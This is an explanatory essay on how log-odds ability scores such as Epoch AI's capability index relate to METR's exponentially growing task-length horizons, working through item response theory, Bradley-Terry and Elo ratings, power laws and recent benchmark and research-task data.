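# Exponential growth in AI capability and linear growth in log-odds ability scores

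## Odds, log-odds and ability scores

Two of the best-known measures of AI progress produce charts with very different shapes. One is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, plots this length against release dates and gets a steep exponential curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The other measure is an ability score, which a statistical model computes from results on many benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare their systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects these results, finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Both charts cover the same models, including OpenAI's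 o3 and GPT-5.

A common explanation for the steady rise in ability scores is that capability is growing exponentially. On this account, the scores are in log-odds, and taking a logarithm turns an exponential into a straight line. Does exponential growth in capability imply a straight line in the scores, and can that line be used to forecast future models?

### Probability, odds and log-odds

If a model succeeds on a task with probability P, its odds of success are P/(1 − P), the number of successes per failure. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, 80% means odds of 4, and 20% means odds of 1/4. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at a 50% success rate, positive above that and negative below. It has no upper or lower limit, whereas a success rate must lie between 0% and 100%.

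| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.14 | −2 |
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.4 | 2 |

Each step down the table multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and adds 1 to the log-odds. The success rate rises unevenly, by 23 percentage points from 50% to 73% and then by 15 from 73% to 88%. The steps shrink to almost nothing near 100%, where going from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. The same thing happens near the bottom of the range. In results that Epoch AI published for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano scored 8% at its high reasoning setting and the larger GPT-5 mini scored 19% at its medium setting. That difference of 11 percentage points raises the log-odds from −2.44 to −1.45, about as much as going from 50% to 73%.

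On an ordinary chart axis, equal distances stand for equal additions. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications, so the marks for 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. An exponentially growing quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and so it climbs a logarithmic axis by the same distance each time. In symbols, if y = y₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, then

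log y = log y₀ + (log 2 / T) · t

which is the equation of a straight line in t.

The same goes for odds. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the odds of success on some task are 1/8 for the first model, then 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The odds grow exponentially, doubling every year, while the log-odds grow linearly, rising by 0.69 a year from −2.08 to 2.08. The same results, expressed as success rates, are 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%, which trace the S-shaped curve familiar from benchmark charts.

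### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A success rate depends on the task as much as on the model that attempts it. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separates the two. Psychometricians developed it for educational testing, where they needed to compare students who had sat different exams, and it estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of successes and failures. Its simplest member, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

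log-odds of success = θ − b

where θ is the ability of the test-taker and b the difficulty of the task. Solving for the probability gives P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), the logistic curve. The choice of that curve is an assumption, and a curve in this role goes by the name of link function. When ability equals difficulty the log-odds are 0 and the success rate is 50%. That gives difficulty its definition: it is the ability at which a test-taker succeeds half the time.

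The two-parameter model adds a number for each task, its discrimination a:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

Discrimination (a) is how fast the log-odds rise with ability. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted this version to AI agents' results on software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and other tasks. They point out that a task with a = 0 is uninformative, because strong and weak models do equally well on it. A task with a high value sharply separates models whose ability is just below its difficulty from those just above.

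Suppose model A has an ability of 0 and model B has an ability of 1. Both attempt a file-renaming task with b = 0 and a = 1, and a debugging task with b = 1 and a = 2.

| | Renaming (b = 0, a = 1) | Debugging (b = 1, a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0) | 1 × (0 − 0) = 0, or 50% | 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, or 12% |
| Model B (θ = 1) | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, or 73% | 2 × (1 − 1) = 0, or 50% |

Model B is one unit more able than model A, so its odds of success are 2.7 times as high as model A's on the renaming task and 7.4 times as high on the debugging task. A unit of ability is therefore a unit of log-odds only on a task whose discrimination is 1, which people often leave out when they describe ability scores as "measured in log-odds".

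A computer estimates θ, a and b by searching for the values that best reproduce the observed results. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they did take. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the work behind Epoch AI's index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The estimates are least reliable where every score is near 0% or 100%. For instance, Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them.

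### The arbitrary zero and unit

Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the equations. Add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, and model B faces the renaming task with 101 − 100 instead of 1 − 0, which is the same gap and the same 73%. The unit is just as free in the two-parameter model. Multiply all abilities and difficulties by 10, divide all discriminations by 10, and a(θ − b) comes out as before for every model on every task. No quantity of data can favour one of these versions over another, since they all predict the same results. (In the one-parameter model only the shift is free, because there is no a to absorb a stretch.)

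The zero and unit of an ability scale are conventions. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and the original GPT-4 1.60. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which puts GPT-4 at 126.2. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the first scale and 1.19 times on the second, but neither ratio is meaningful because the zero is arbitrary.

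The ratio of two gaps stays the same when a scale is shifted or stretched. The gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.25 times the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 on the older scale and 1.19 times on the newer one. The small difference comes from later data and a different fitting procedure. The algebra cannot establish whether equal gaps in score represent equal gains in capability.

### Strengths, contests and chess ratings

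Exponentiating both sides of the one-parameter equation gives

odds of success = e^θ / e^b

so that e^θ acts as a strength, and e^b as the resistance the task puts up. If two models attempt the same task, e^b cancels, and the ratio of their odds equals the ratio of their strengths. A model with twice the strength has twice the odds on every task, easy or hard. Adding a constant to all the abilities multiplies every strength by the same factor and leaves the ratios alone.

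In the two-parameter model, the ratio of odds is the ratio of strengths raised to the power a, the task's discrimination. Doubling the strength therefore doubles the odds on a task with a discrimination of 1 and quadruples them on a task with a discrimination of 2. The ratio of strengths also depends on the unit of ability, which is arbitrary, so "twice as strong" has a definite meaning only once a unit is chosen. Halving the unit doubles every ability score, so a model that was three times as strong as another becomes nine times as strong, though no prediction changes.

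Statisticians have long used the same formula for contests. In the Bradley-Terry model, player i has a positive strength πᵢ and beats player j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The odds are then πᵢ/πⱼ, and the log-odds are λᵢ − λⱼ, where λ is the logarithm of π. This is the one-parameter IRT equation with the opponent's λ in place of the task's difficulty. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952.

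A second way to get from tests to contests is to consider only the cases in which exactly one of two candidates, i and j, passes the same test. Under the one-parameter model, the probability that i is the one who passes is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), whatever the test's difficulty. A record of passes and failures on shared tasks can therefore be treated as a tournament between the models.

The formula is based on a rule that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues, following the statistician I. J. Good, show that a requirement of this kind leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so log-odds ratings add up along a chain of opponents.

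Elo ratings, which rank chess players, have the same form in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by 10, so one unit of θ corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Leaving draws aside, a player who is 200 points ahead has winning odds of 3.2, or a 76% chance. Both Elo ratings and θ can rise indefinitely without the success rate passing 100%.

### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

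The time horizon of a model is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues first timed human professionals on software tasks and then fitted, for each AI model, the equation

log-odds of success = β(log h − log t)

where t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. It has the shape of the two-parameter model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from a clock, where ordinary IRT would infer it from the models' own results, and the slope β belongs to the AI model where a belonged to the task.

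The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* against reading it as the time an AI system can work by itself. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on roughly a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

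The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an ability score fitted to whole benchmarks. Its equation, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* has it, is

score = logistic(α(C − D))

where C is the ability of the model (its ECI), D the difficulty of the benchmark and α the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. The fit uses benchmark results alone, with no information about release dates or computing power, so a straight line over time is not something Epoch AI built into it. The slopes differ a good deal. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from a score of 20% to a score of 80% is a rise of 2.77 in log-odds, which takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Ten more ECI points multiply a model's odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

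ECI has no maximum, and Epoch AI notes that a model's value can shift a little when new results for other models are added to the joint fit. The larger simplification is the use of a single number, which Ho and colleagues grant cannot capture what an AI model can do. Their number still predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 results, with an average R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.81. Its errors followed recognisable patterns. For example, several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the handling of images.

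Trend lines through the ECI use only frontier models, meaning models that scored higher than every model released before them. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, is a frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is not, because it scored 161.1 and came out a month later. The two models' 90% intervals overlap almost entirely, so measurement noise can determine whether a model counts as a frontier model.

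## The argument from exponential capability to linear ability

In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues set out the argument in one short passage. They wanted to predict how long people would need for a task from AI models' results alone, and the argument was their reason for expecting a simple relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes a person. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. On any task, the log-odds of success equal a(θ − b).
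2. So θ is a logarithmic measure of a model's capability.
3. Capability grows exponentially over time.
4. So θ grows linearly over time.
5. The time horizon h also grows exponentially over time.
6. So θ is proportional to log h.
7. Difficulty b is on the same scale as θ, so it is linear in the logarithm of the human time for a task.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 are premises and the other four are inferences. For the exponential growth of capability, Liu and colleagues appeal to "prior scaling analyses" but cite none at that point. It is also unclear what they mean by "capability". In a footnote they reserve the word for the underlying trait that θ approximates, but in the derivation they express capability as odds of success. Scaling analyses usually concern inputs, such as the size of a network or the computation used to train it, while the best-known exponential in AI is an output, the length of task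 a model can complete. The inference from exponential capability to linear ability is true by definition if capability means odds, but if it means an input or an output, the inference needs a further law, which could be false.

### Capability as odds of success

Wright (1992), in *Rasch Model derived from Ratio-Scale Counts*, attributes the odds reading to Georg Rasch, after whom the one-parameter model is named. On this reading, capability is an AI model's strength, e^θ, so θ is the logarithm of capability. "Capability grows exponentially" and "θ grows linearly" then describe the same fact, so neither can explain the other.

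The odds on a fixed task need not multiply by the same factor every year. Whether they do is an empirical question. Suppose the best model's odds on some task are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years. Its success rate improves every year, from 50% to 83%, but the log-odds rise by 0.69, then by 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. An ability score θ fitted to results like these would rise more slowly each year. If the odds instead grew faster than exponentially, θ would curve upwards.

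*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's data with an item response model and compares four possible paths for ability over time: a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a flexible power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four fit the existing results about equally well, but only the straight line means exponential growth in odds.

Odds of success may also be a poor measure of what people mean by capability. A 2026 essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, gives the example of a model that beats another 99.9% of the time on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but that does not mean it is a thousand times better at coding.

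### One ability trend, many growth rates

Even if capability does mean odds, the two-parameter model gives it no single growth rate. When θ rises by 1, the odds on a task multiply by e^a, where a is the task's discrimination. Suppose θ rises by exactly 1 unit a year:

| Discrimination | Odds multiply each year by | Odds double every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 16.6 months |
| 1 | 2.72 | 8.3 months |
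| 2 | 7.39 | 4.2 months |

The same models show exponential growth on all three tasks, but the doubling time differs by a factor of four. Real tasks differ at least as much. Liu and colleagues estimate a discrimination of 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. A one-unit increase in θ therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 50 on METR's tasks and by 3 on GDPval's.

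Averaging the odds across tasks does not solve the problem, because the fastest-growing task increasingly dominates the average. If a model starts with odds of 1 on each of the three tasks in the table, its average odds rise 3.9-fold in the first year, 5.5-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Someone who tracked average odds would report accelerating progress, even though the ability score rose linearly. A statement such as "capability doubles every eight months" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, or at least the discrimination.

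### Capability as an input

An input such as training compute has no built-in connection with log-odds. Call the input X, and let it grow exponentially at a rate g:

X = X₀ · e^(gt), so t = (1/g) · log(X/X₀)

Ability depends on the input through some function, θ = f(X). If ability is to grow linearly, as θ = θ₀ + rt, then substituting for t gives

θ = θ₀ + (r/g) · log(X/X₀)

The function f must therefore be logarithmic over the range that X covers. Putting this into the equation for log-odds and exponentiating both sides gives

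odds of success = constant × X^(a·r/g)

which is a power law. Multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, it takes four times the input to double the odds. The exponent contains the discrimination a, so each task has its own power law.

Exponential growth in the input produces linear growth in ability only under the power law. The table below compares three rules for converting input into ability, with an input that starts at 2 and doubles every year.

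| Year | Input X | θ = log₂ X | θ = X/2 | θ = 1 + log₂(log₂ X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 16 | 3.32 |

The three rules match for two years and then diverge. If ability is proportional to the input, it also grows exponentially, and the odds grow as the exponential of an exponential. If ability follows the logarithm of the logarithm of the input, progress slows every year even though the input keeps doubling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) identifies this double logarithm as a boundary. On a measure that has no upper limit but grows more slowly than this, a developer's lead over a rival shrinks toward zero in the long run, even if the developer's compute grows at a faster exponential rate.

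A straight line in θ would not prove the power law either. If X grew as the exponential of an exponential and θ grew as the double logarithm of X, θ would still follow a straight line, because the double logarithm undoes the double exponential.

Board games are a clear case where the power law holds. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained agents on Connect Four and Pentago with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so playing strength grew as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. Ignoring draws, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute had odds of about 3.5 to 1 of winning. The relation broke down close to perfect play, where extra compute could no longer improve an agent's play.

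Some researchers take the logarithmic form for granted. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) computes Elo ratings for agents in single-player environments by treating their scores as simulated matches. It then fits the ratings as a linear function of log compute because Elo is already a logarithmic scale. But the scale guarantees only that a rating linear in log compute is equivalent to strength following a power law in compute. Whether either relationship holds has to be tested empirically.

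*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) compares the power-law form with an alternative for a different input, the time a model spends working on a task. In its fitted power law, log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of working time, at a rate that depends on both the model and the category of task. In the alternative, the score itself is linear in log time. On later evaluations, the power law had a typical error of 2.50 points, compared with 2.83 for the alternative, and was more accurate in eight of ten categories. These results modestly support a power law, though not one with the same exponent for all models and tasks.

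### Capability as task length

If capability means the time horizon, the law that links it to log-odds is already part of METR's method. Exponentiating METR's equation, log-odds = β(log h − log t), gives

odds of success = (h/t)^β

so the odds on a task of fixed length t are a power of the horizon. As long as β is the same for every model, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals adds the same amount to the log-odds each time. METR's original method gives each model its own β. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a single shared β predicted results on held-out tasks better on 11 of 12 measures, so the simplification looks reasonable for METR's tasks.

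A different and quite natural picture of long tasks breaks the link. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model has the same small chance of a fatal error at each one. Its success rate then decays exponentially with the length of the task. As Fogelson and colleagues explain, the horizon in this case is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Here is what happens on an eight-hour task as the horizon keeps doubling:

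| Horizon | Success rate | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | −5.5 | |
| 2 hours | 6% | −2.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 hours | 25% | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0 | 1.1 |
| 16 hours | 71% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 32 hours | 84% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 64 hours | 92% | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The horizon grows exponentially throughout, but each doubling adds less to the log-odds than the one before. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) considers both forms for puzzles that combine mathematics and programming, and notes that METR's curve gets its greater flexibility from an extra parameter for every model. The two forms differ most where models nearly always fail, as they do at first on a benchmark of very long tasks.

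### From trends over time to the difficulty of tasks

The last steps of the argument bring in the time horizon. "θ is proportional to log h" cannot be literally right, because the zero of θ is arbitrary and so is the zero of log h. Measuring horizons in minutes instead of hours adds 4.1 to every value of log h and changes nothing about the models. What follows from the two trends is a linear relation with an intercept:

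θ = c + k · log h

Liu and colleagues included an intercept when they fitted the relation to data, so the slip did no harm.

A more serious weakness is that a linear relation holds between any two quantities that rise steadily with time. The balance of a savings account with a fixed interest rate grows exponentially, so by the same algebra θ is linear in the logarithm of the balance, even though the balance does not measure the difficulty of software tasks.

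Horizons are more closely connected to θ than bank balances are. Difficulty and the horizon are both defined by a 50% success rate, so a model's ability should match the difficulty of a typical task as long as its horizon. If difficulty is linear in log human time, then ability is linear in log horizon. But Kwa and colleagues already use human time as a proxy for difficulty when they estimate a horizon, so the trend in horizons is not independent evidence for the relation between difficulty and human time. Independent evidence has to come from comparisons that do not depend on calendar time, either among tasks or among models of about the same age.

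Liu and colleagues compared difficulty with human time across tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from successes and failures alone, and found a close straight-line fit with human time on METR's tasks (R² = 0.81). This regression is much better evidence than the derivation that precedes it. Nguyen and Fithian went further by allowing the relation to be nonlinear. Across 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, they found that difficulty is close to linear in log human time over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. While models' horizons were in the flat range, ability and log horizon could not both have risen at a steady rate, because a small gain in ability would have moved the horizon through most of that range. Nguyen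 and Fithian also see no reason in principle why longer tasks, once someone builds them, should continue the linear pattern.

The relation also holds only on average. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty, though a straight line fits the centre of the spread fairly well.

The relation between task length and difficulty is far weaker outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based workplace task. When tasks took humans ten times as long, the log-odds of an acceptable result were only 0.27 lower, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. In roughly half of the job families, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero, so human time could not be usefully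 converted into difficulty in those families.

A shallow slope also means that a given gain in ability lengthens the horizon more. Mertens and colleagues estimate that between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length, that gain makes the horizon about 40 times as long, which is more than five doublings in 15 months. They estimate a doubling time of 2.7 months. If the slope had been ten times as steep, the same gain would have lengthened the horizon by less than half. The growth rate of a horizon therefore depends on how quickly tasks get harder with length as well as on how quickly models improve.

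Comparisons among models give less support than they appear to. When Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched the ability scores from their model to match METR's chart, the two sets of points almost coincided. The rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own recalculated horizons did. They suggest that METR's method may in effect be estimating ability and expressing it in hours. If so, the exponential growth in horizons and the linear growth in ability are, at least on METR's tasks, the same finding plotted on different axes, and their agreement is not further confirmation.

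Ability scores from other benchmarks offer a more independent check. Liu and colleagues note that the scores of Ho and colleagues correlate with METR's horizons across models. But those models came out over several years, and both measures rose over that time, which would produce a correlation even if they measured different things. The agreement is less certain among models of similar age. For example, Epoch AI's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at the end of 2025, while Liu and colleagues' estimates put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of it, a difference they attribute to the choice of benchmarks.

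## Task length, the capability measure that has grown exponentially

### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues express an AI model's ability as a task length, so they first needed to know how long each task takes a skilled person. They assembled 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single actions that take at most 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 are software tasks that take between 1 minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of 8 hours. For example, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

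The timings came from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. This leaves out failed attempts, which made up almost half of the attempts at the longer tasks (272 of 558). The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

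Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Where a task had a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human performance. For each model they looked for the horizon h and the slope β that best reproduced its passes and failures in METR's equation, log-odds = β(log h − log t), where t is the human time for the task. The slope determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and it can be worked out roughly from another of their results. A success rate of 80% means log-odds of 1.39, so β × log(h₅₀/h₈₀) = 1.39, where h₅₀ and h₈₀ are the lengths of task at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Taking five as typical gives a β of 0.86, and each doubling of task length then lowers the log-odds by 0.6. A model with a horizon of one hour would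 have these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a one-hour horizon fails nearly a quarter of 15-minute tasks and completes nearly a quarter of four-hour tasks.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted log h against each model's announcement date and fitted a straight line to 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025. The line corresponds to h doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, the oldest model, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, the newest, has one of 110 minutes. The researchers trust the slope of the line more than the position of any one model, because an unusually easy selection of tasks would raise every horizon together.

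### Why an exponential horizon is a straight line in ability

In METR's equation, the ability term is log h, the logarithm of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals is by construction a linear rise in ability.

The data could still have contradicted this account. Horizons might not have grown exponentially. The slope β might have drifted from one generation of models to the next, so that doubling the horizon no longer added a fixed amount to the log-odds. Or log human time might be a poor measure of how hard tasks are for AI models, in which case log h would not really measure ability.

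On the slope, the evidence up to 2025 is reassuring. The 80% horizon follows from the 50% horizon by

log h₈₀ = log h₅₀ − 1.39/β

so if newer models had steeper slopes, their 80% horizons would have been catching up with their 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. The two lines run almost parallel, as they should if β has no trend.

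### Faster growth since 2024

The growth rate has not been constant. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay further above their long-run trend line than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals, but the doubling time since 2024 was estimated at 89 days, less than half the long-run figure.

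Individual models show the same change in pace. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizons for several well-known releases. The last two columns below are calculated from these horizons.

| Model | Released | Horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 0 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 3.3 | 6.3 |
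| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 7.5 | 3.0 |

(METR's original suite had put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes.) The last row is unreliable because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon's doubling time after GPT-5 would be about 8 months at the lower end and less than a month and a half at the upper end. As Lee explains, to estimate a horizon METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When a model passes nearly everything, a horizon of 15 hours and one of 50 fit its results almost equally well.

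A change in doubling time shows up as a bend in ability. If the horizon doubles every 207 days for some years and every 89 days after that, log h follows a straight line up to the change and a steeper one from then on. Assuming the same slope of 0.86 throughout, the doubling times METR has published since 2025, together with one from its latest update, translate as follows:

| Doubling time | Horizon multiplies each year by | log h rises each year by | Log-odds on a task of fixed length rise each year by |
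|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019 to 2025) | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 89 days (since 2024, as of January 2026) | 17 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published the update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work that could speed up AI research. The old suite had run out of hard tasks, so they added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks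 that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, somewhat longer than January's 89 days. The two figures come from different tasks and different models, so the gap is weak evidence of a slowdown. A 110-day doubling time still amounts to about tenfold growth a year, the same rate estimated in *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 commentary. The commentary predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of compute spending.

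The update also covered tests of work that depends on judgement, on which the models did much worse. In one exercise, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the outcome.

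The log-odds of a 0% success rate are minus infinity, so a run with no successes can show only that ability is below some level. For example, if the researchers had judged 20 designs, a true success rate as high as 14% would still have had a 5% chance of producing no useful designs. A single round with no successes also cannot show whether models are improving at the task, or how fast.

Reinforcement learning is easy to apply to tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose correctness is hard to verify.

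Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 2025. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the model works or whether resources are limited. For tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Messiness would then lower the line of ability without changing its slope. It is unknown whether this also holds for judgement, since even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

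### A comparison with real research work

OpenAI has published figures that do not depend on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents completed research tasks inside the company by themselves, sorted by the time a person would need. Between March and October 2026 the estimated success rates rose in both groups:

| Estimated human time | March | October | Rise in log-odds |
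|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

The two groups improved almost equally in percentage points, by 23 and 22, but the longer tasks improved more in log-odds. METR's latest doubling time and a slope of 0.86 predict a log-odds rise of 1.16 over the same seven months, which is between the rises for the two groups. The data are too rough to expect such close agreement, but they suggest that success on ordinary research work has been rising at roughly the pace of METR's benchmark.

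OpenAI's agents succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while METR's horizon for the best models is much longer, at around a working week. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that serve its models. That gap of 2.4 in log-odds is as large as the effect of making a task 16 times longer at METR's typical slope.

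Naam's reading of OpenAI's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is harsher. He argues that real work is messier than any benchmark, that models can manage only much shorter stretches of it than of benchmark tasks, and that this gap is widening. He finds that the time horizon at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

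OpenAI's two groups of tasks suggest how that could happen while success rates were rising quickly. Doubling the length of a task lowered the log-odds by 0.69 in March and by only 0.46 in October. If we place each group at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a straight line through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon on the same lines goes from 13 minutes to 16. These 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data and could easily be wrong. Still, they illustrate that when β falls, the 50% horizon can more than double while the 80% horizon barely moves, and neither by itself measures how fast ability is growing.

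### Human time as a unit

METR's time horizons depend on estimates of how long tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculations, treating those times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is longer than the successful attempts alone suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

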